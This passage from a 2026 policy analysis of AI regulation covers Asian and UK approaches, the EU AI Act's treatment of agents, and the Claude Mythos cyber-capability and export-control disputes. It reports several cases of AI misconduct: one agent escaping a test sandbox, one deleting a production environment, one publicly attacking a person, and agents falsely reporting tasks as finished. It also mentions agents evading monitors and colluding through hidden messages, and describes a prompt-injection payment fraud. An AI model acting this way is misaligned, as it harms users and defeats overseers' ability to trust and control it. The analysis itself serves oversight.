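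IMDA appears to have revised the framework since, as LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists a version 1.5 from June 2026. The framework addresses deployers, so it has little bearing on the developer of a model with dangerous hacking skills. Singapore treats that problem mostly as a research matter. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, sets research priorities, including measuring loss-of-control risk and controlling highly capable systems. It has a companion report on agents and creates no duties for companies.

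### The United Kingdom tests models without a statute

In a 2023 white paper, the British government left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance, and gave them five general principles to apply in their own fields. A new government promised in July 2024 to introduce a law regulating developers of the most powerful models, but the United Kingdom still has no such law. Developers have no special duties based on a model's training compute or its ability to hack, although people who use a model to break into computers can be prosecuted under computer misuse law.

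The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Leading developers give it access to their models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. Its researchers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or evade human control. They can then tell the developer about weaknesses, warn other parts of government and publish what they find.

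The Institute can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement because anyone can download their parameters. According to researchers cited by The Tribune, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed one of the Institute's test sandboxes in August 2026.

A developer that keeps its weights private has much more control over testing. It can refuse access, choose which version to hand over, allow too little time for testing, or release the model the day after a bad result. The Institute has no power to demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine. Companies cooperate partly to get expert testing and a good relationship with a government, but these incentives are weakest when a company expects a result that would delay a profitable launch.

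On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, though its recommendations do not bind the government. A much narrower act could close the largest gap in cyber testing by giving the Institute a right of access to the most capable models before release.

### What stricter enforcement would change

The table shows the position in the five countries as of December 2026. "Binding" means that a law creates a duty, even if there is no penalty for breaching it.

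| Country | What triggers coverage | Cyber capability | Agents | Loss of control or AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public (binding) | Providers must act on illegal use they discover (binding); export ban proposed for models with strong attack abilities (draft) | Opinions of May 2026 and security guidelines (not binding); mandatory standard in preparation | Framework 3.0 covers resistance to shutdown, escape from tests and self-improvement (not binding) |
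| South Korea | More than 10^26 FLOP plus further criteria, or use in one of ten high-impact fields (binding) | Not named; part of the general duty to assess risk | No separate rules | Not named; part of the general duty to assess risk |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business (binding, without penalties) | Criminal use mentioned as a danger | No separate rules in the Act | Not mentioned in the Act |
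| Singapore | Deploying an agent (not binding) | Left mainly to research and general law | Framework of January 2026 (not binding) | Research priorities (not binding) |
| United Kingdom | No trigger specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No separate statute | Voluntary testing and research |

If all five governments enforced their existing texts as strictly as they could, the change would be greatest in South Korea, where the safety duties are already law and the ministry only has to end the grace period. But the ministry could not raise the maximum fine, which is set by the law itself and is trivial for any company able to pay for 10^26 FLOP of training.

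Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom have deliberately taken a different approach from the EU, and their officials have almost no rules to enforce against the developer of a dangerous model. Only new legislation would change that. China would also need new legislation to cover a laboratory's internal models, because the 2023 Measures do not apply to models that never reach the public, however strictly the CAC enforces them. South Korea may have a similar gap, because its Act defines a developer as someone who both develops and provides AI.

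In China, the design of rules for agents is harder to separate from their enforcement. Regulators already enforce their binding rules, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that AI enforcement intensified significantly in late 2025. The CAC helped write the Opinions on agents and also oversees the filings required of public AI services. A company with a pending filing has good reason to follow the CAC's advice even if it isn't law, so a non-binding text probably influences companies more in China than it would in the UK.

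## 2025 to spring 2026: existing rules are applied to agents

China and Singapore issued separate documents on AI agents in 2026. The EU has instead applied its existing AI Act, which has no rules written specifically for agents. Agents were already causing damage. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent running on software called OpenClaw wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

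The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the Act's definitions of system and model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it also counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for help with evaluating their safety and security.

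Three 2026 analyses of the Act agree that agents are generally AI systems, but they disagree about how well rules written for products with a fixed purpose can control software that chooses its own next step.

### One office agent and three companies

Suppose a software firm in Vienna builds an office agent on a model it rents from a large American developer. The firm lets the agent read and send email, make payments, and write and run code. A furniture wholesaler in Porto subscribes and uses the agent to answer suppliers, pay invoices and tidy stock lists.

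The American developer is the provider of the model, the Vienna firm is the provider of the system, and the wholesaler is the system's deployer. Adding tools does not normally make the Vienna firm a provider of the model too, because the model's weights stay the same. But Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that a firm might become a model provider without retraining anything if the software it adds creates significant new risks. They concede that this is unclear until the Court of Justice rules, since such risks could equally be said to belong to the system.

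Each company knows something the others need. The developer has to tell the Vienna firm what the model can and cannot do, but it cannot foresee every risk that appears once someone connects the model to particular tools. The Vienna firm knows the tools but not, for example, how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act requires developers to disclose that much detail. Only the wholesaler knows which suppliers it trusts and how much money is in the account.

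If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also consider how people could use it in agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that nobody has settled how far this duty extends. The developer would surely have to test the model with access to a command line, but it is less obvious that the tests must also include access to a payment account and a stranger's inbox.

The Act requires little of the Vienna firm when its agent does ordinary office work. From 2 August 2026, transparency rules require the firm to ensure that people who interact directly with the agent know it is an AI, and that machines can recognise the agent's text as AI-generated.

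Even these rules are disputed. Hacker and Holweg think that if the agent emails a supplier's sales manager, nobody has to tell the manager that an AI wrote the message, because the manager only receives the agent's output. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) extends the duty to disclose to everyone whose interests the agent's actions affect, including people who receive its emails. The rule covers direct interaction, which favours Hacker and Holweg's view for a single message. But a manager who exchanges six emails with the agent about a late delivery is in much the same position as someone using a chatbot.

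The Act's bans also apply to agents, and the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The wholesaler might tell the agent to recover unpaid bills, and the agent might then pressure elderly customers in ways that seriously harm them. Hacker and Holweg read these bans as covering what a system does as well as what it is for, so both the wholesaler and the Vienna firm could be in breach even if neither intended this.

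The AI Office supervises the American developer, while national authorities generally supervise the Vienna firm and the wholesaler. If the developer sold its own office agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent.

### When the office agent becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's detailed requirements for systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its purpose falls in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure.

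Access to a bank account or a command line does not by itself make an agent high-risk. In a survey of common types of agent, Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that pays invoices as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness, and one that repairs servers only if it helps to run critical infrastructure. The wholesaler's agent could empty the company's account in a few minutes and still be subject only to transparency duties.

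Now the wholesaler needs a warehouse manager and asks the agent to rank 80 applications. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so one of the companies must take on a provider's duties. Which company that is depends on what counts as the agent's "intended purpose" when its maker sells it for general office work.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a general purpose is not enough to make a system high-risk. On their reading, the agent was not high-risk when it went on sale, because the Vienna firm did not design it for hiring. The wholesaler changed the agent's purpose when it used the agent to rank applicants, and so became the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

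The Commission took a different view a month later. Its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses. The exclusion must be consistent across the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material shows that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The table compares the results.

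| What the companies do | If a general purpose is not enough | Under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| The Vienna firm sells the agent for any office task, and the wholesaler only pays invoices with it | Not high-risk | High-risk; the Vienna firm is the provider |
| The Vienna firm sells it for any office task, and the wholesaler ranks applicants | High-risk; the wholesaler becomes the provider | High-risk; the Vienna firm is the provider |
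| The Vienna firm consistently excludes all high-risk uses, and the wholesaler ranks applicants anyway | High-risk; the wholesaler becomes the provider | High-risk; the wholesaler becomes the provider |
| The Vienna firm advertises the agent for sorting applications but excludes hiring in its terms | Probably high-risk; the Vienna firm is the provider | High-risk; the Vienna firm is the provider |

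Hacker and Holweg mainly argue that Article 25, which covers systems that become high-risk when somebody changes their purpose, would be pointless if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start. This does not defeat the draft guidelines, because the article would still apply to customers who ignore an exclusion. The Act's history supports their side better, because the member states proposed a very similar rule in 2022 and the final Act has separate duties for models instead.

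In practice the two readings may lead to much the same result. A software firm loses little by excluding high-risk uses, so under the draft most sellers of general office agents would probably do so. Customers such as the wholesaler would then become the providers if they ignored the exclusion, as they would on Hacker and Holweg's reading.

The wholesaler would struggle to comply because, like the Dutch firm under the 2021 draft, it would have to answer for training data it has never seen. Amendments to the Act in 2026 require a system's original provider to help a company in this position by supplying technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. The exclusion that protects the Vienna firm therefore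 also means that the firm doesn't have to help the wholesaler.

This is defensible between the two companies, because the wholesaler had a warning. It doesn't help the 80 applicants, who will have been ranked by a system that nobody can properly document. Before the amendments, Hacker and Holweg wanted the duty to cooperate to also cover the developers of the underlying models. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the amended rule still appears to cover only the original provider of the system, even though the American developer knows the most about the training data.

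### Stopping an agent that has already sent the email

Beyond the uncertainty about classification, Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes one can draw a boundary around a model or system when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. In their view, these assumptions hold for most conventional AI but can easily fail when an agent acts and adapts by itself.

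Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which for a machine tool usually means that the blade stops turning.

The office agent ranks the 80 applicants, invites eight to interview and rejects the other 72, all in less than a minute. Ten minutes later, an employee notices that the agent misread every foreign qualification. The stop button still works, but the agent has already sent the invitations and rejections. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown needs a trigger that somebody thought of beforehand, and that some actions make it impossible to restore an earlier state.

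Nannini and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same article. They argue that if an action is irreversible and the risk assessment finds the remaining danger unacceptable, reviewing the action afterwards is not enough, and the provider has to build in a way to intervene in time. The Vienna firm could make the agent hold all rejections until an employee approves them. The agent could meanwhile arrange the eight interviews, since they don't depend on the rejections.

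They also insist that such limits must lie outside the model, because the model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, or an attacker may override it. If the agent only has to summarise email, the software connecting it to the inbox should not offer a command for sending or deleting anything. External limits matter more when training has rewarded a model for getting round its monitors, since it may keep doing so. Nannini and colleagues cite tests of deployed agents by Shapira and others, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

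The wording of Article 14 supports their reading. It requires effective oversight and lists the stop button as one way to achieve it, which leaves room for an approval step. Oversight is harder when an agent makes thousands of small decisions, none of which seems worth a human's attention. If an employee has to approve all of them, the agent saves little work, and the employee will soon approve them without reading them. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that such a person can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

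Hacker and Holweg agree that people may be unable to monitor a fast agent in real time. They propose a compulsory schedule that sets how often someone reviews the agent's work, what the review covers and how to document it. Such reviews work better against gradual mistakes than sudden ones. A weekly review might have revealed that the agent was misreading foreign qualifications, but only after the first applicants had been rejected.

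Another weakness, which Gardhouse and colleagues note, is that the provider must design oversight measures but the Act does not clearly require the deployer to put them into practice. The deployer only has to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign competent staff. The Vienna firm could close most of this gap by making approval a fixed part of the product, which the Act allows. If the wholesaler can turn the approval step off, much depends on how strictly a court reads the duty to follow instructions.

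### An agent that changes after the sale

An agent's risks depend on where it works and what it can access. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A risk assessment based on the second trial in Anthropic's offices would have missed most of these failures.

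Under the Act, a later change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment, and a customer who makes the modification can become the system's provider.

Adding a tool to an agent that is not high-risk has no such consequence unless the tool gives the agent a high-risk purpose. The wholesaler could connect its office agent to a second bank account without changing the agent's legal class, but connecting the agent to recruitment software to rank applicants would make it high-risk.

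Whether a change to a high-risk agent counts as substantial depends on what the provider planned. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent chooses among tools that the provider has listed, tested and documented, its choices are part of the original design. If the agent keeps training and its weights change, the change may well be substantial unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour drifts without anyone changing it, for example because it accumulates notes from earlier sessions or combines its tools in a new way.

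The agent in the Porto office might record which candidates the manager chose after each round of hiring and, after a year of such notes, begin to rank applicants from two local firms above everyone else. The Vienna firm has issued no update and the wholesaler has changed no settings, so the modification has no specific date. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the test is whether a software change altered the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way, whether it increased the risk, and whether someone then supplied the modified product. Nannini and colleagues observe that this test was designed for separate updates, and they regard its mismatch with continuous adaptation as the deepest tension in the present framework.

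They nevertheless argue that the provider should save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference exceeds a set limit. They also argue that a provider that cannot trace such drift in a high-risk agent cannot lawfully sell it in the EU. They present this as current law, which is premature because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

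Nannini and colleagues agree with Gardhouse and colleagues that many agents could not meet the requirements today. Gardhouse and colleagues treat this as evidence that the requirements suit agents badly, while Nannini and colleagues treat it as a reason to keep those agents off the market until their makers can comply. The second view is more convincing as a reading of the law, since a product that is hard to make safe is not exempt from safety rules. But Nannini and colleagues admit that reliable methods for evaluating agents do not yet exist, so their reading would in effect ban some products, and lawmakers never discussed such a ban.

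Hacker and Holweg are more doubtful, warning that logging every step an agent takes could be technically difficult and use an enormous amount of storage and energy. Periodic snapshots would need less space, but they would show that the agent's preferences had shifted between March and April without necessarily showing why.

### Harm that arises between two agents

The wholesaler's agent now deals with a supplier's agent, which another company built. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and the supplier's agent reads the page and sends out new bank details. The wholesaler's agent checks that the message comes from the supplier's real account and pays a €40,000 invoice to the attacker. Each step, the message and the payment, looks ordinary on its own.

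None of the companies can see the whole sequence. The supplier can find out which page its agent read, the wholesaler knows why its agent paid, and the two developers may know how their models respond to hidden instructions. Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents once they establish a causal link to their product. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link can be very hard to find when several agents are involved. Companies that make tools for agents may be neither model providers nor system providers, and for high-risk systems the Act leaves cooperation with them largely to contracts.

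The Code of Practice recognises that AI systems can collude or clash. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, it gives no guidance on how to reduce harm that comes from the interaction itself, and does not settle whether model developers are responsible for that harm. They want the AI Office to decide this. Gardhouse and colleagues also suggest that the Office, or another central body, should pool the information companies already report under the Act.

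Nannini and colleagues call for technical controls on the communication between agents. They cite work by Schroeder de Witt on attacks that spread from one agent to the next, and on agents that coordinate through hidden messages. Securing each agent separately does not stop such attacks. The wholesaler could, for instance, have its payment software block any change of bank details that comes from another agent until an employee has telephoned the supplier.

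Hacker and Holweg want oversight to focus on the "orchestration layer", the software that divides a task among several agents and collects their results. This works well if one company runs all the agents, because that company can record every exchange and pause the whole group. But nobody orchestrates the wholesaler's agent and the supplier's agent. They belong to different businesses, and neither business can inspect the other's logs.

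Hacker and Holweg's proposals on contract law are more useful for that situation. An agent's acts would normally bind the company that uses it. Each agent would also carry a machine-readable statement of its authority. Some transactions, such as those above €1 million in certain sectors, would be off limits to agents or need extra safeguards. If the supplier's agent had carried a statement that it had no authority to change bank details, the wholesaler's agent could have checked the statement and refused to pay. The scheme would also make it easier to decide who bears the loss, but it would do less about harm to outsiders who have no contract with either company.

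### Whether agents need rules of their own

Hacker and Holweg consider whether the Act should have a new category for "base agents", which many companies could build into their own products, as they now do with general-purpose models. Their best example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A mistake could do great damage, but the agent has no high-risk purpose. If it runs on a small model, the duties for models with systemic risk may not apply either. Under the new category, the company that assembles such an agent would have to assess its risks once, so its customers would not have to repeat the work.

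The paper argues against creating a separate category for agents for now. It argues that most of the danger comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties if the model is powerful enough, and that a new layer of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents. Other EU laws also cover part of the risk, including the rules on liability and the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main security requirements for digital products apply from December 2027. The paper finds "no major urgency" for reform, though it predicts that the case for a separate category will grow stronger as agents become more independent of any one model.

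Nannini and colleagues are less reassured by the other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act protects software against intruders, but it does not require that an agent cause no harm in normal operation. The EU's general product safety rules probably don't cover software sold without a physical product. They conclude that no law requires agents that are not high-risk to meet a general safety standard before sale. The Kiro incident supports this conclusion, since Gardhouse and Oueslati describe it as a malfunction, not an attack. The fault also lay partly in what the agent had permission to delete, which a model's developer does not decide for every company that uses the model.

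Data protection law fills part of the gap because it applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the authority advises that an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people. The office agent in Porto does all three when it reads a stranger's email, opens personnel files and sends a reply. The wholesaler could follow this advice by requiring a person to approve replies to unknown senders. But data protection law covers only personal data, and a mistaken payment or a deleted stock list may involve none.

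Besides better drafting, Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to monitor how agents behave after release, and to have the staff and technical means to do so, because a report filed before the sale soon goes out of date. They also point to California and New York, whose laws place duties on the developer regardless of an agent's purpose. But those laws would not cover the Vienna firm, because it has never trained a frontier model.

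## Spring 2026: Claude Mythos turns attention to cyber capability

When the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner hacking exercises. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, but did not release it to the public. Within two months, the Trump administration, which had resisted most AI regulation, ordered a federal review process for such models, and European officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos.

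### What the British tests found

The most detailed independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute. It first used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

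Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intruder must combine many. The Institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

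Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the test shows that the model can do this but not how reliably. An attacker may not need reliability, because at a success rate of 30 percent, three independent attempts give about a two-in-three chance that at least one will work.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could at least attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, although it got stuck in the ordinary IT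 part.

In May the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If a legislature had in April defined a dangerous model as one that could finish the second range, a model would have met the definition about five weeks later.

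The Institute's forecasts went out of date almost as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

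Results also improved when the testers allowed the model more computing power, a gain that training compute does not measure. They let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still rising at that limit.

### The same skill finds flaws for both sides

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. The first partners were mainly American and included government agencies, companies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The programme later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

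The ability to find software flaws is much harder to ban than nerve gas. Hardly anyone has a good reason to own nerve gas, but programmers have to find flaws before they can repair them. A rule based on the user's purpose is not much easier to apply, because a thief and a security engineer can submit the same code with the same request.

Suppose the model can find a serious flaw in booking software that 300 hospitals use. The software's maker needs 20 days to write a patch, and the slowest hospitals need another 40 to install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day and a criminal group finds the flaw at once, the group has up to 60 days to exploit it. If the maker gets the model 30 days before everyone else, the group has up to 30 days. With a 60-day head start, every hospital has installed the patch by the time the group gets the model.

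The model is equally capable in all three cases, so a regulator cannot determine from a test of its abilities how much harm its release will do. The regulator also has to know who gets access first and how quickly they can use it.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the software writer Drew Breunig, who infers from the Institute's results that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. A large bank can probably afford that, but two volunteers who maintain a free software library cannot, even if the bank's systems depend on it.

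In April, Anthropic decided which organizations would get early access to Claude Mythos, and no law specified how it should choose. It had good reasons to start with companies whose software millions of people use. But a hospital in Lisbon, for example, had no public criteria to apply under and no authority to appeal to.

### Whether a release to partners reaches the EU market

Anthropic's duties under the AI Act depend mostly on whether it placed Claude Mythos on the EU market. The legal definition of placing a model on the market covers free supply and does not require an offer to the general public. It does not mention vetted partners, so whether giving them access counts probably depends on where they are and what they do with the model.

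Mythos Preview does not enter the EU market when an American bank uses it only in New York, but it probably does when a Dutch bank receives free access and uses it to search its own payment software for flaws. Anthropic could reply that a preview is still part of development, and the EU's general guide to product rules does exempt pre-production units that a maker hands over for testing. But the Dutch bank would be using the model to test its payment software, not testing the model. The exemption fits better if a public agency receives the model to evaluate it.

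California's law is clearer, because its definition of deployment excludes only access given for developing or evaluating the model. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, which is neither, so Anthropic probably had to publish a transparency report for the model. The report did not have to cover the help the model could give a human hacker, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it.

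The European question became less important in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Techzine describes it as the same model as the new Mythos 5 but with more restrictions. If the two share a training run, the Commission would probably treat them as one model. Selling Fable 5 to ordinary customers in the EU would then have placed that model on the market, and Anthropic would have to include Mythos 5 in its risk assessment.

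Anthropic would then have the four duties under Article 55, including reducing systemic risk and protecting the model from theft. None of them requires a public release or forbids a restricted one. The Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, lists staged access as a possible safeguard. In *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, Kuśmierz regards Project Glasswing as a practical example of compliance because it combines staged access with vetted users.

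This is a good argument for reading "placing on the market" broadly. If a release to European partners did not count, a developer could avoid Article 55 by using one of the safeguards that the Code recommends for complying with it. The broad reading still would not cover a company that gave its model only to partners outside the EU, even if someone later used the model to attack a European hospital.

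Restricted access also makes the security duty more important. A thief who copied the model's weights could give them to anyone, and vetting 200 partners would then achieve little. If partners use the model over the internet, the weights can stay with Anthropic, but each partner's account is another way for an intruder to reach the model.

### Europe asks for access

The European Commission spent weeks seeking access to Mythos without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI meanwhile offered its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European businesses and governments. IAPP reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

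The Commission could not compel Anthropic to do anything until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. He evidently assumed that the Act would apply to Mythos even though Anthropic had given it only to selected partners.

After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on security and other terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model. On 12 June the American government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5. ENISA still had no access on 1 July, the Commission confirmed in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude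 Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September for defensive use only. It began testing about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. By then a newer version, 5.1, existed, but neither ENISA nor the British Institute received it, according to an insider cited by Techzine.

The Brussels research institute CEPS (2026) complained in June that the EU was "queuing" for access to a threat to its own infrastructure. CEPS wants the AI Office to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports. The complaint was fair at the time, but since August the Commission has been able to request access to a model for evaluation. This power is for supervision, however, and doesn't entitle ENISA, a hospital or a power company to use the model for defence. Europeans still need the provider's consent for that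 and, as events in June showed, the consent of the US government.

### What Washington could demand and what it obtained

No federal statute required Anthropic to show Mythos Preview to the government before giving it to partners. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, but under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Prosecutors could charge people who broke into computers with a model's help, but they had no comparable power over a developer that had merely built a capable model.

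President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to recent models, particularly Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before any release to other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose those partners.

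If Anthropic had followed this procedure before announcing Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, the government could have begun testing around 8 March. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations and avoid delays.

The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit. But a company cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, and may never learn the result. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American threshold with the AI Act's public criteria. Secrecy has some justification, since a published list of tests could show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models for the tests. But secrecy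 also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA treats companies equally.

The government finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary, but companies may be under pressure to join. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warns that a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly urged Meta in late June to submit its models for review.

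On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger step and sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

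According to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, says that the letter contained no details and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

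Anthropic described the supposed bypass as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. If this is accurate, the government and the company were arguing about the dual-use problem, because a safeguard that blocked every such request would also block defenders. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right because the government did not publish its evidence.

Mayer Brown raises several doubts about the letter's legal basis. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had advised in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the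 letter annulled.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners of Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether it is lawful.

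In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review the "legal ceiling" on what the executive can do without Congress. He was probably right that no existing statute clearly lets the government compel a developer to submit a model. Yet the executive got two models switched off worldwide without one. The table compares what American authorities could require with what they obtained.

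| Instrument | What the authorities could require | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a transparency report, but no access to the model and no delay | Public documents |
| CAISI's agreements | Nothing | Tests of major developers' models before release |
| Executive order of 2 June | Nothing from developers, although the NSA can classify their models without consent | A framework for up to 30 days of early access |
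| Export letter of 12 June | A licence for use by any foreign person, on a disputed legal basis | Both models switched off for everyone, then a gradual return |
| White House accord of 29 September | Nothing | Promises of internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |

The government could also influence a release without sending a letter. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown its next models to officials and, at their request, would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step. No statute set the criteria for choosing the partners or limited how long the restriction could last.

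Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary September accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

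In June, on the day it lost two products, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in this position, but the export letter is good evidence for it. A statute could have required officials to give reasons and a court to review them. It could also have let the government restrict one dangerous function without cutting off office workers in Canada from the whole model.

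### GPT-6 Astra and restrictions on part of a model

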